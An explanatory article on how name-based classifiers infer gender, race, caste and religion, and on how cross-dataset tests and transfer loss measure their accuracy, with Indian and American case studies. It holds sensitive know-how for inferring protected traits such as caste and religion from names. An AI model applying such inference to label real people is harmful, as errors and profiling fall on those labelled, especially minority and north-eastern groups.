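# Cross-dataset testing of name-based gender and ethnicity classifiers

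## How name classifiers work and how a cross-dataset test is run

A name-based classifier is a program that guesses a person's gender, race, ethnicity, nationality or caste from their name. Developers build most of them from a name corpus, a collection of personal names with a label for each, such as a voter file that records race or a birth register that records sex. They then report how often the program correctly labels names held back from that corpus. Users apply the program to names from other sources, such as journal articles or website accounts, where its accuracy can be much lower. A cross-dataset test measures this drop by scoring the classifier on a corpus that was not used to train it.

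People use name classifiers when their records contain names but not the attribute they want to study. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, list several American examples, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which adopted a name-based method to enforce fair-lending law, and health researchers who track racial disparities. Political scientists infer the race and gender of the people whom journals cite, employers hire and voters elect, as Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) note in *Who Gets Counted?*. In the study of science, *Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) relies on inferred gender for 14.7 million authors in 58 countries. At Yahoo, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, needed users' gender to check recommendation systems for bias at a time when many internet firms had stopped asking new users for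 it.

### Four kinds of classifier

Take an American called Avery Smith, and suppose a researcher has the name, the home address and nothing else.

The simplest tool is a frequency table, which lists how many people with each name belong to each group. The US Social Security Administration publishes such counts for babies born since 1880. In 2018 it recorded 8,053 girls and 2,098 boys named Avery, so a table built from that year gives a person named Avery a 79 percent probability of being female. With Hu and colleagues' counts for all years up to 2018, the probability is 70 percent. The researcher then chooses a cut-off for assigning a label. Avery is labelled female under a simple majority rule but gets no label if the cut-off is 90 percent. Names missing from the table also get no label.

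Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) predicts race, and in its standard form it uses the surname and the address but not the first name. From the US census it takes the racial make-up of everyone called Smith and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, and combines them by Bayes' rule. For a racial group r, a surname s and a neighbourhood g:

P(r | s, g) = [P(r | g) × P(r | s) / P(r)] ÷ Σ [P(r′ | g) × P(r′ | s) / P(r′)]

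The sum runs over all racial groups r′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. P(r) is the group's share of the national population. Both of the other terms already reflect the national mix, so dividing by P(r) keeps it from counting twice. As an invented example, suppose people named Smith are 70 percent White, 23 percent Black and 7 percent other, the country is 60, 12 and 28 percent, and Avery Smith's neighbourhood is 30, 60 and 10 percent. The three products are then 0.35, 1.15 and 0.025, and dividing each by their sum gives a prediction of 23 percent White, 75 percent Black and 2 percent other. The surname alone would have led to a prediction of White.

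The formula holds only if surname and neighbourhood are independent once race is known. Dasanaike and Imai point out that this can fail because Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans all count as Asian but have different surnames and often live in different places. The census file of April 2026 lists the 156,620 surnames with at least 100 bearers, which cover about 90 percent of the population. For everybody else, the usual software uses the national shares P(r) in place of P(r | s). The surname then adds no information, and the prediction is the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

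A character model reads a name as a sequence of letters, so it can score names that were not in its training data. The linear version that Hu and colleagues built first marks the beginning and end of the name, so that Avery becomes `_Avery_`, and then cuts it into every run of one to seven characters, such as `A`, `ry_` and `very_`. The end marker distinguishes the "ia" at the end of Julia from the "ia" in the middle of Brian, and adding the markers raised the model's score by between one and three percent. Each piece gets a weight that reflects how much more common it is in men's names than in women's, and a logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted evidence and turns the total into a probability) gives the chance that the bearer is male. A final "a" is very strong evidence that the bearer is female. In the Social Security data, 34.7 percent of women have a first name that ends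 in "a", against 1 percent of men. The model can also memorize short names, much as a frequency table would, because a name like `_Avery_` fits within the seven-character limit.

Other character models use neural networks. Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018), in *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, split names into overlapping two-letter pieces, so Smith becomes Sm, mi, it and th. They fed the pieces in order to a long short-term memory network, which updates a running summary with each piece and then outputs a probability for each racial group. They trained the network on Florida's voter file and published it as the package ethnicolr.

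The newest kind of classifier is a large language model, which needs no name corpus. Pipal and colleagues instructed two commercial models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the likely gender of academic authors and to reply only with Male, Female or Unknown. For Avery Smith, the message would end with the name and the country code US. A second instruction asked for race, with six categories and Unknown. The models return one word without a probability, or sometimes a refusal. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, explains that this works without labelled examples because the models' training text contains full names alongside ethnic, religious and national identifiers. Given a name and a place, the best models Dasanaike tried were right for 83.8 percent of people in US voter files, compared with 78.0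 percent for BISG supplemented with further name data.

When a language model classifies names, the wording of the request is part of the classifier, because changing it can change the results. Pipal and colleagues tested Haiku on 200 Chinese names. With one wording, it labelled 8 percent of the names and was right on 94 percent of those. When the researchers asked instead which gender each name more commonly goes with, it labelled every name and was right on 55 percent, not much better than chance.

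### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, and it makes a classifier look better than it is when one group is large. Sood and Laohaprapanon tested a surname-only model on 197,562 Florida voters held out of training. Since 74 percent of these voters were non-Hispanic White, labelling everyone White would have been 74 percent accurate. The model was 81 percent accurate, but it correctly labelled only 21 percent of the Black voters.

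That last figure is the model's recall for Black voters, the share of a group's members whom the classifier finds. Precision is the share of the people it places in the group who belong there, and for Black voters it was 0.64. The F1 score is the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low when either of them is low; here it is 0.32. With many groups, researchers must also decide how to average the scores. The classifier in *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026), which distinguishes 99 nationalities, has an F1 of 0.68 if each country counts in proportion to its names and 0.35 if all countries count equally. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who wants to know how the model treats Bhutanese names needs the lower one.

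The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier's probabilities separate men from women, without needing a cut-off. It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly drawn man a higher probability of being male than a randomly drawn woman, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. *Researcher Population Pyramids* included a country only if the paper's classifier reached an AUC of 0.8 there on two separate benchmarks, one from a database of company executives and one from a dictionary of names. Bangladesh, China, India and South Korea fell short on the dictionary benchmark, so the study excluded them, although they include two of the world's largest research systems.

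Classifiers can leave names unlabelled. Coverage is the share of names that get a usable label, conditional accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct, and total accuracy is the product of the two, so an unlabelled name counts as an error. Pipal and colleagues tested several tools on 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, and counted a label as correct if it matched the gender of most people with the name. Genderize.io, a commercial service that uses first-name frequencies from many countries, labelled 79.3 percent of the names and got 70.4 percent of those right, for a total accuracy of 55.8 percent. Gemini labelled 28.4 percent and got 87.7 percent of those right, for a total accuracy of 24.9 percent. Which tool is better depends on whether the user can do without labels for about seven names in ten, and on whether the unlabelled names differ from the rest.

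A tester also chooses whether to count each distinct name once or each person once, and this choice can change a score more than the choice of model does. In the invented corpus below, 1,000 people share five names.

| Name | Women | Men | Classifier's label | Right for the name's majority? | People labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | 0 | 500 | male | yes | 500 |
| Mary | 400 | 0 | female | yes | 400 |
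| Avery | 72 | 18 | female | yes | 72 |
| Negar | 6 | 0 | male | no | 0 |
| Ilya | 0 | 4 | female | no | 0 |
| Total | 478 | 522 | | 3 of 5 (60%) | 972 of 1,000 (97.2%) |

The classifier is right for 60 percent of names but 97.2 percent of people, because rare names make up most of the list and hardly any of the population. Even a perfect classifier could reach only 98.2 percent per person here, because 18 men are called Avery and a name classifier gives everyone with the same name the same label. In tests by Hu and colleagues, Negar, a Persian woman's name, was among the linear model's worst errors.

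Real corpora show the same gap between per-name and per-person accuracy. In the Yahoo data of Hu and colleagues, 72 percent of distinct first names occur only once, and their linear model was 80.0 percent accurate per name and 87.6 percent per person. In the Chinese sample, weighting each name by its number of bearers raises the accuracy of Genderize.io from 70.4 to 84.2 percent and that of Gemini from 87.7 to 97.6 percent. A per-person score is useful for estimating how many people in a population will get the wrong label. The per-name score is a harder test and a better guide to performance in a population with many unusual names. Because the two scores measure different things, comparing one paper's per-name figure with another's per-person figure is not a valid way to judge either model.

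### From the in-domain test to the cross-test matrix

An in-domain test scores a classifier on held-out names from its own training corpus. The developer splits the corpus at random, often using 70 or 80 percent for training and the rest for testing. If the split is over people, a common name like Mary will appear in both sets, and the test will partly measure whether the model has memorized it. Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names*, avoided this by keeping one copy of each name, with the label most of its bearers have, before making a 70:30 split, so their scores are per name.

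A cross-dataset test replaces the held-out names with names from a different corpus. The training corpus is called the source corpus and the other the target corpus. Both must use the same categories, which may require merging some. Ming and colleagues, for example, mapped their predictions for 99 nationalities onto the 39 groups of an older tool to compare the two. The metric and weighting must also be the same for both corpora. The tester must decide how to handle names that occur in both. In one test, Hu and colleagues removed every name that was in the training data. This isolates the model's performance on new names, but the test no longer represents an ordinary user's data, where most people have names that appeared in training.

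With several corpora, the natural design is to train one model on each and test every model on all of them. The results form a cross-test matrix with one row per training corpus, one column per test corpus, and the in-domain scores on the diagonal. The layout became known through computer vision. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained the same kind of model on each of six photograph collections to recognise cars and people, using equal numbers of training pictures so that collection size would not affect the comparison. For cars, the average score (average precision, in percent) was 53.4 when training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not. Torralba and Efros read the rows to see how well models trained on one collection perform on the others, and the columns to see how easy each collection is for models trained elsewhere.

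Name researchers have since used the design for Indian exam records and electoral rolls, and for American baby names and Yahoo accounts. An invented matrix shows how to read the result. Its two corpora are a tidy birth register and a list of web accounts, and its scores are accuracies in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on register | Tested on web accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 95 | 80 |
| Web accounts | 93 | 84 |

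The obvious comparison runs along the top row. The register model scores 95 at home and 80 on the web accounts, a drop of 15 points, and it is tempting to conclude that the model has transferred badly. But the drop mixes two things, the model's unfamiliarity with web names and the difficulty of the web names for anybody. To separate them one looks down the right-hand column. A model trained on the web accounts themselves gets only 84 there. So 11 of the 15 points reflect a harder target, and 4 reflect poor transfer:

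95 − 80 = (95 − 84) + (84 − 80)

The 4-point difference is the transfer loss, which Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) defined for product-review classifiers in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*. It is the error of a model trained on the source and tested on the target, minus the error of a baseline model trained and tested on the target (here, 20 − 16). They also used the ratio of the two errors (here, 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25) because differences don't average well across targets that vary widely in difficulty.

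The bottom row shows how misleading the drop can be on its own. The web model's score rises from 84 on its own dataset to 93 on the register, yet it still scores 2 points lower there than the model trained on the register. The same thing happens with real data. In Torralba and Efros's matrix, a program trained to recognise people on the PASCAL collection scored 20.7 on PASCAL and averaged 27.1 on the other collections, since some of them had much easier pictures.

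Some target datasets may be hard for reasons that training cannot fix. One is that men and women share names. In the Chinese sample of Pipal and colleagues, which deliberately over-represented ambiguous names, a classifier that always chose the more common gender for each name would be right for 79.7 percent of bearers on average, and no classifier that sees only the name can beat that. Wrong labels in the target have a similar effect. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced a collection of benchmarks for models that meet unfamiliar data, describes a case from outside the study of names that the researchers examined but left out of the collection. A model that predicted whether a pedestrian stopped by the New York police carried a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and districts than for others. Training models specifically on those groups and districts did not narrow the gaps, which suggests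 that their records were noisier.

A weakness of the transfer loss is that it requires labels for the target corpus. Researchers who need a classifier usually don't have labels for everyone, so they have to use a labelled sample. If that sample is small, the model trained on it will perform poorly, making the target look harder than it is and the transfer loss too low. This is why Torralba and Efros kept the training sets equal in size. Hu and colleagues' two corpora differed greatly in size, with 98,400 distinct names in one and 21 million in the other.

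### Three ways in which two corpora can differ

A transfer loss shows that the model learned something from the source corpus that does not hold in the target corpus. Three probabilities help identify the cause: P(name), how common each name is; P(group), how large each group is; and P(group | name), the share of a name's bearers who belong to each group. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift by which of these probabilities change and which stay fixed.

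Under covariate shift, P(name) changes but P(group | name) does not. Ming and colleagues compared the first names of authors at American institutions with US birth records for 1954 to 1999. George was slightly more common among the authors than in the records, while Brittany had only 12 percent of its expected frequency, presumably because most Brittanys were still too young to have published much. Someone named Brittany is almost certainly a woman in both datasets. Covariate shift can lower performance because the target dataset contains more of the names that the model already found difficult, or because it contains names that were rare or missing in training. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) treats these two effects as separate terms in the loss.

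Label shift is a change in P(group) while P(name | group), the naming habits within each group, stays the same. Suppose that women are four times as likely as men to be called Avery. In a corpus that is half women, 80 percent of the Averys are women. In the membership list of a profession that is one-fifth women, only half of them are, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. P(group | name) has changed, so a model that learned the 80 percent figure will classify too many of these members as women.

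Concept shift is a change in P(group | name) that comes from the names themselves. The strict definition holds P(name) fixed, though it rarely is between real corpora. Hu and colleagues give the example of Andrea, which is a man's name in Italian and a woman's name in English, German and Spanish. A model trained on American births will mislabel Italian men named Andrea. Adding more American births won't fix this, and the developer couldn't detect the problem from the American corpus alone.

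## Regional coverage: Indian exam records tested against electoral rolls

Names in India vary so much by region that a corpus from one part of the country can miss names that are common in another. Dhingra and Sood (2023), in *Instate*, trained a neural network to predict a person's state from their surname, using 438 million entries from Indian electoral rolls. For 57.9 percent of surnames outside the training data, its top prediction was the state where most people with that surname live. Always predicting Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, would be right for about 17 percent of people. A gender classifier that uses full names will encounter unfamiliar surnames, and often unfamiliar given names, when it is applied to a new region. This is covariate shift, and Vahini and colleagues (2022) measured its possible effect by testing gender classifiers across three Indian corpora.

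### Three corpora

Two of the corpora come from exams. Vahini and colleagues collected the 2014 and 2015 student results published by the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national school board. These records name each student's father and mother but don't give the student's gender, so the researchers trained on the parents' names, labelling fathers male and mothers female. The other corpus comes from All India Engineering Entrance Examination (AIEEE) records for 2009 to 2011, which also include the candidate's state and caste category. It seems to consist of parents' names too, since it has exactly 358,522 names of each gender, and the paper's caste counts, with one entry per candidate, add up to nearly the same number, 358,511.

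The third corpus (ER) comes from electoral rolls, the public lists of registered voters, in nine states and territories: Delhi, Goa, Daman, and the north-eastern states of Arunachal Pradesh, Manipur, Meghalaya, Mizoram, Nagaland and Sikkim. Vahini and colleagues used only rolls in English, which largely explains this unusual selection. According to the list of languages that Sood and Dhingra (2018) compiled for their *Indian Electoral Rolls PDF Corpus*, all nine publish rolls in English, while Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Maharashtra and West Bengal publish only in other languages.

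| Corpus | Years | Female names | Male names | Distinct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBSE | 2014–2015 | 194,423 | 194,413 | 172,530 |
| AIEEE | 2009–2011 | 358,522 | 358,522 | 471,869 |
| ER | not given | 10,405,236 | 11,632,598 | 7,484,424 |

The last column adds up the paper's separate counts for each exam year or state. The paper doesn't say that these are counts of distinct names, but they appear to be. The full ER corpus has 22.04 million names, nearly the same as the 21.97 million voters in the same nine places in 2019, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The state counts add up to only a third of the corpus total, close to the 7.63 million unique names that the paper reports overall.

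Counting distinct names instead of voters shifts the corpus toward the north-east. Delhi had 13.7 million voters in 2019 but contributes only 2.4 million names, because many of its voters share a full name. Meghalaya had 1.9 million voters and contributes 1.5 million names. The six north-eastern states, which have less than 1 percent of India's voters, account for 32 percent of the voters in the nine places but 57 percent of the distinct names.

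Vahini and colleagues kept one copy of each name before their 70:30 split, so a test on the ER corpus uses mostly north-eastern names, even though most of the voters live in Delhi. When a name had equal numbers of female and male bearers, they chose its label arbitrarily.

The study compared eight kinds of classifier, all of which used the full name because the order of its parts varies across India. Four were neural networks first trained on large amounts of text, then on labelled names. These included BERT, initially trained on English text, and MuRIL, initially trained on text in 17 Indian languages, some of it in Latin letters.

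In the in-domain tests, all eight classifiers did best on CBSE names and worst on ER names. MuRIL was 97.1 percent accurate on CBSE and 92.5 percent on ER, while a simple logistic regression fell from 91.0 to 73.6 percent. Three commercial services, tested on 500 names from each corpus, also did worse on ER names, scoring between 50 and 71, compared with 81 to 93 on CBSE names.

Vahini and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate the General caste category from the categories for which the government reserves places. Only AIEEE had caste labels, so they could not run a cross-dataset test. Adding the candidate's state to the name raised the accuracy of every model, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent for BERT. The state thus carries some information about caste that the models could not get from the name.

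### The cross-test matrix

The table gives F1 scores for gender, in percent, with MuRIL before the slash and BERT after it.

| Trained on | Tested on CBSE | Tested on AIEEE | Tested on ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBSE | 97.04 / 96.94 | 90.72 / 89.50 | 77.93 / 78.15 |
| AIEEE | 97.00 / 96.96 | 95.90 / 95.99 | 79.35 / 79.53 |
| ER | 97.28 / 97.28 | 95.31 / 94.84 | 92.45 / 92.52 |

The MuRIL model trained on CBSE loses about 19 points when it moves to the ER names. A model trained on ER itself scores only 92.45 there, so part of the drop comes from the difficulty of the names:

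97.04 − 77.93 = (97.04 − 92.45) + (92.45 − 77.93)

19.11 = 4.59 + 14.52

Of the CBSE model's 19.1-point drop on the ER names, 4.6 points reflect the greater difficulty of those names, and the other 14.5 are transfer loss. The CBSE model makes 2.9 times as many errors on the ER names as the model trained on them. The AIEEE model has a transfer loss of 13.1 points on the same names. BERT's losses are almost identical, so the cause is probably the corpora and not either network's pretraining.

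The loss nearly disappears in the opposite direction. The MuRIL model trained on electoral rolls (ER) scores 0.6 points below the AIEEE-trained model on AIEEE names and 0.2 points above the CBSE-trained model on CBSE names.

Vahini and colleagues write that the models trained on the two exam corpora do well on each other's names because both corpora cover the whole country. The AIEEE model does match the CBSE model on CBSE names, but the CBSE model scores 5.2 points below the AIEEE model on AIEEE names, and 6.5 points below with BERT. So there is also a smaller one-way loss between the two exam corpora, which a lack of north-eastern names does not obviously explain.

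### Does the loss come from coverage or from size?

Vahini and colleagues attribute the poor scores on ER names to the small number of north-eastern names in the exam corpora. This is plausible given the voter figures, because if a national exam drew candidates from each state in proportion to its voters, fewer than 1% would come from the six north-eastern states in the ER corpus. The paper doesn't report how many candidates came from these states, although the AIEEE records give each candidate's state.

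A shortage of north-eastern names would cause a one-way loss only if the ER corpus also contained most of the kinds of name found in the exam records, which Delhi may provide. When Dhingra and Sood tested their network on 1,000 surnames from each state, its top three guesses included the right state for 37.6 percent of Delhi's surnames, the lowest figure in the country. The figure was between 81 and 90 percent for five of the six north-eastern states and 54 percent for Manipur. Delhi's surnames are hard to place because so many of them also occur elsewhere, as one would expect in a city of migrants. Training on 2.4 million names from Delhi would then cover much of what the exam corpora contain, whereas training on exam records would cover few names like those of Meghalaya or Mizoram. Surnames are only indirect evidence, though, because given names are usually better indicators of gender.

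The explanation also implies a specific level of performance on north-eastern names. Suppose that the CBSE model labels 95 percent of the names from Delhi, Goa and Daman correctly. These make up 43 percent of the ER names, and the model's overall accuracy is about 78 percent, so its accuracy on the north-eastern names would have to be:

(78 − 0.43 × 95) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 65 percent

Random guessing would score about 50 percent. A model that had learned letter patterns from names in other parts of India could easily do this badly on names from unrelated languages. On the same assumptions, the CBSE model would score about 85 if the states were weighted by their number of voters, because the north-eastern share would fall from 57 to 32 percent. Counting each distinct name once therefore causes some of the measured loss.

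The error examples in the paper fit the regional explanation but do little to test it. The paper lists Embha Lyngdoh, a man, and Basanta Thapa, a woman, as ER names that both the best neural network and the best commercial service got wrong. Lyngdoh is a surname from Meghalaya, and Thapa is a Nepali surname that is common in Sikkim. But the network made these mistakes in the in-domain test, after training on the rolls, so they help to explain why the ER names are 4.6 points harder but are little evidence about the other 14.5 points. A more relevant example is Dogin Yapyang, a woman in the AIEEE corpus with what looks like a north-eastern name, whom the AIEEE model labelled male. One name is weak evidence, and the same list includes errors on names from other regions, such as Pullammagari Chinna Maddileti.

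Another possible explanation is that the ER corpus is much larger. It has 43 times as many distinct names as CBSE and 16 times as many as AIEEE, and a network trained on more names learns more spellings and more of the letter patterns that go with each gender. Unlike regional coverage, size would also explain why the large losses in the matrix all occur when a model trained on a smaller corpus is tested on a larger one.

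Size could also explain why the ER model does so well on exam names. The rolls include none of the large southern states, yet the model loses only 0.6 points on the AIEEE corpus, which has many southern names. That loss should be larger if missing regions always hurt performance badly. Alternatively, southern names may appear in the rolls through migrants to Delhi, or may resemble northern names enough for the same letter patterns to work.

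A rough calculation from the matrix suggests that size explains only part of the ER model's advantage over the AIEEE model. AIEEE has 2.7 times as many distinct names as CBSE, or about one and a half doublings, and training on it instead of CBSE raises MuRIL's score on the ER names by only 1.4 points, or about one point per doubling. ER is four doublings larger than AIEEE, so at the same rate its size would add about 4 points. The ER model is 13 points better than the AIEEE model, which leaves about 9 points for other causes. This estimate gives an order of magnitude at best, because it rests on a single comparison between two corpora that also differ in years and kind of exam.

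The 9 points also do not have to come from the north-east. The exam corpora consist of the names of people with a child in school or applying to college, whereas the rolls include adults of every age, including young people with newer names and old people whose names have gone out of fashion. The exam corpora may therefore be missing names from some generations as well as some regions.

Two additional training runs could largely separate the effects of size and regional coverage by changing one while holding the other fixed. One would use a random sample of ER names as large as the CBSE corpus, which keeps the regional mix but removes the advantage in size. The other would use all the ER names except those from the six north-eastern states, which leaves 3.2 million names, still 19 times as many as CBSE. The table shows the scores expected on the ER names if size or regional coverage were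 the only cause. Vahini and colleagues measured the scores in the top and bottom rows.

| Training names | Number | If size is the cause | If coverage is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBSE | 0.17 million | 78 | 78 |
| Random sample of ER | 0.17 million | about 78 | about 92 |
| ER without the north-east | 3.2 million | about 92 | about 78 |
| All of ER | 7.5 million | 92 | 92 |

The real results would probably fall between these extremes, and where they fell would show how much each cause contributes. Vahini and colleagues published neither run. Training sets of equal size, like those of Torralba and Efros, would have removed the larger corpus's advantage from the whole matrix.

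Scoring the existing CBSE model separately on each state's names would take less work, since it needs no new training. If the model did well on Delhi names and badly on Meghalaya names, the results would show where the loss occurs, but its cause would still be uncertain. A model trained on too few names might also make most of its mistakes where names are most varied, as in Meghalaya, which has about 60 percent as many distinct names as Delhi but only a seventh of the voters.

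Whether size or coverage is the main cause determines which names a developer should collect. If it is size, more names from any part of India would help, but if it is coverage, a few tens of thousands of north-eastern names might help more than millions more from Delhi. Vahini and colleagues later used a MuRIL classifier to label users of Koo, an Indian social network, without knowing the users' home states.

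### Later tests on Indian names

*It's All in the Name* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2023) gives some evidence that a small corpus can transfer well if it covers the right region. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi trained character models to separate Muslim from non-Muslim names, using a 2006 survey of over 115,000 rural households in 17 states, including Uttar Pradesh, in which respondents stated their religion. The survey had about 99,000 distinct names, fewer than the CBSE corpus. They tested the models on a list of 20,000 heads of household in rural Uttar Pradesh.

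The models did worse on the Uttar Pradesh list than on the survey, and the researchers traced the drop to missing surnames. About 60 percent of the people on the list had only a first name, compared with 5 percent in the survey. In both corpora, the F1 score was about 85 for people with only a first name and about 96 for people with a full name. As a rough check, averaging 85 and 96 in these proportions gives about 95 for the survey and 89 for Uttar Pradesh.

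Adding the name of a parent or spouse, who usually has the same religion, removed most of the gap between the survey and the Uttar Pradesh list. For women, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's logistic regression scored 93.8 on the survey and 85.6 on the list with one name, and 96.7 and 95.9 with both names.

This result does not settle the question about the electoral rolls. Religion may be easier to transfer than gender, because letters such as F, Q and Z are typical of Muslim names across India. The labels for Uttar Pradesh also came from two annotators who read the names, so if a name suggested the wrong religion, a model misled in the same way would be marked correct. However, the annotators' labels matched the stated religion for 99.2 percent of 1,000 names from the survey. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi did not train a model on the Uttar Pradesh list, so there is no in-domain baseline for computing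 a transfer loss. But their like-with-like comparison could be applied to the rolls by matching names on region instead of length.

Accuracy also varies by region for language models, which have no source corpus in the usual sense. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), accuracy on four caste categories was 74.0 percent for names from Bihar and 57.0 percent for village heads in Rajasthan, whose names have less consistent caste markers. For Scheduled Tribes, one of the four categories, the order was reversed, with 58.7 percent in Bihar and 72.0 percent in Rajasthan.

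Other recent work still relies on in-domain tests. *Decoding Gender* (2025) trained a classifier on 3.13 million Indian names from electoral data, websites and scripts that generate artificial names. The classifier reached 96 percent accuracy, but the abstract mentions no test on an outside corpus and lists the shortage of north-eastern names as a weakness. MuRIL scored about as high on the exam corpora, where north-eastern names were also scarce, and its results suggest that a classifier can reach such a score and still be much less accurate on those names.

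*Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) trained a religion classifier on 1.3 million entries from matrimonial records, checked it on held-out names, and applied it to politicians and company directors. When the classifier was less than 90 percent confident, the name went to a group of three language models. This safeguard depends on the classifier being unsure about unfamiliar names, which cannot be tested with held-out names from the same records.

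*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, by Ash, Asher and colleagues, used a neural network to infer the gender and religion of judges and defendants in more than 5 million criminal cases from across India. The network learned gender from Delhi's voter rolls, which are a better source than most single regions' rolls because Delhi's population is mixed. But if poor regional coverage was the reason the exam models did badly, a classifier trained on Delhi would still mislabel many north-eastern defendants, and these errors would barely lower a national accuracy figure because the region is so small.

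Broader data are now available in naampy, a free software package that its developers describe in appeler's *About naampy*. It draws on electoral rolls from 31 states and territories, including rolls in languages other than English, and gives the proportions of women and men for each first name, state and year of birth. If a name is missing, a character model estimates the proportion of its bearers who are women, with a root mean squared error of 0.22 on test names. This error is again an average over the whole corpus, but the underlying tables keep the states separate, so a researcher could use them to train models of equal size on different regions and test each one on all the others.

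## Breadth of the corpus: rare and foreign names

The Indian corpora all hold names from one country. A corpus can also be too narrow because it leaves out rare names or names from other countries. A 2021 gender study by Hu and colleagues is relevant to both problems. It uses the Social Security Administration (SSA) register of American births, which covers 351.7 million babies with 98,400 distinct first names, and a sample of more than 100 million Yahoo and AOL accounts, which has over 200 times as many distinct first names.

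The SSA list is short partly because, according to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*, it covers only births in the United States and omits names with fewer than five occurrences to protect privacy. In the Yahoo data, most distinct names belong to only one user each. Yahoo's users also come from many countries, so the most common woman's name is Maria rather than Mary, and the list includes Björn and Aurélie. About a third of the Yahoo names contain a space, as in Ana Carolina, whereas the SSA deletes spaces and hyphens. About 300,000 names have at least 100 Yahoo users each, which is three times the number of names on the whole SSA list.

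### How the linear model turns letters into a probability

Hu and colleagues trained several character models on these corpora. The linear model introduced earlier was the simplest, and it did as well as the best neural networks. Its per-person AUC on held-out Yahoo names was 0.940, against 0.938 for a long short-term memory network and 0.935 for a version of BERT that reads single letters.

Once the name is marked at both ends and cut into pieces, as with Avery earlier, each piece gets a score called tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency). The score is higher the more often the piece occurs in the name, and lower the more names in the corpus contain it. In Anna, a single "a" therefore counts for little, and a longer, rarer piece such as `nna_` counts for more.

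Next, the model multiplies each number by a log ratio that measures how strongly the piece leans towards one gender:

r = ln( [(1 + M) ÷ (1 + m)] ÷ [(1 + F) ÷ (1 + f)] )

M is the sum of the piece's tf-idf values over all men's names, and m is the number of men's names; F and f are the same for women. Adding 1 keeps the log ratio finite when a piece occurs in names of only one gender. For example, if each occurrence counts as 1 instead of its tf-idf value, and 10 of 1,000 men's names and 350 of 1,000 women's names end in "a", then r = ln(11 ÷ 351), or about −3.5. A piece that is equally common in both lists has a log ratio of zero, so multiplying by the ratio removes it.

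Finally, a logistic regression fits a weight for each piece. A penalty on the total size of the weights tends to set the less useful ones to exactly zero. For Anna, the weighted pieces and a constant add up to −9.01, so the probability of being male is 1 ÷ (1 + e^9.01), about 1 in 8,000. Individual weights are hard to interpret because the pieces overlap. The piece `anna_` has a weight of +0.36, which slightly raises the probability of being male, but `nna_` has a weight of −1.19, which outweighs it.

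With this design, a narrow source corpus can hurt the model because a piece of a name that never occurred in training has no weight. A name from an unfamiliar language therefore gets its score from whatever short pieces it shares with familiar names.

### The Yahoo and SSA cross-test

The matrix below gives the linear model's per-person AUC. The last column covers only the Yahoo names with fewer than 40 bearers.

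| Trained on | Tested on SSA | Tested on Yahoo | Tested on rare Yahoo names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.986 | 0.859 | 0.756 |
| Yahoo | 0.972 | 0.940 | 0.872 |

The SSA model's score drops by 0.127 when it moves to Yahoo names. Of this, 0.046 is the greater difficulty of the Yahoo names and 0.081 is transfer loss:

0.986 − 0.859 = (0.986 − 0.940) + (0.940 − 0.859)

The SSA model ranks a random man and a random woman from the Yahoo data in the wrong order 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 6.0 percent for the Yahoo model. When the Yahoo model is tested on the SSA data, the transfer loss is only 0.014. Most of the loss occurs when a model trained on the narrower corpus is tested on the broader one, as with the Indian exam records and electoral rolls.

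For the rare names the transfer loss grows to 0.116. These names make up about 98 percent of Yahoo's distinct names but belong to only 13 or 14 percent of its users. Hu and colleagues set the boundary at 40 bearers because a majority label is unreliable when few people have a name. By their calculation, if 30 percent of a name's bearers worldwide are men, a company needs about 16 users with that name to be 95 percent sure that most of them will be women; if 40 percent are men, it needs 66. They recommend looking up the gender of names with at least 40 bearers in a table and using the model only for the rest. On those rarer names, a model trained on American births would be 71.0 percent accurate, compared with 79.7 percent for one trained on Yahoo names.

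The neural networks lost even more on rare names. The character-level BERT scored 0.874 when trained on Yahoo names and 0.683 when trained on SSA names, a loss of 0.191. With only about 79,000 training names, the more flexible models seem to have learned patterns more specific to American names.

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to language, since a model trained on mostly English names can't be expected to handle others. Size is a rival explanation, because the Yahoo model learned from 14.7 million names and the SSA model from only 79,000 American names. But the SSA model did slightly better on SSA names, so a small corpus can be enough for the kinds of name it covers. Three of the four neural networks show the same small advantage for SSA training, while the character-based BERT shows the reverse. Size could still matter for the Yahoo names, which are more varied and may need more examples.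 As with the Indian corpora, only training sets of equal size would separate the two explanations.

### How far to trust the four scores

The SSA column is based on only 2,077 names. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the SSA names for testing, nearly 20,000, and then removed every name that also occurred in the Yahoo training data. Because the AUC counts each person once, a handful of the more common names could determine the score, and a difference of 0.014 between two models means little.

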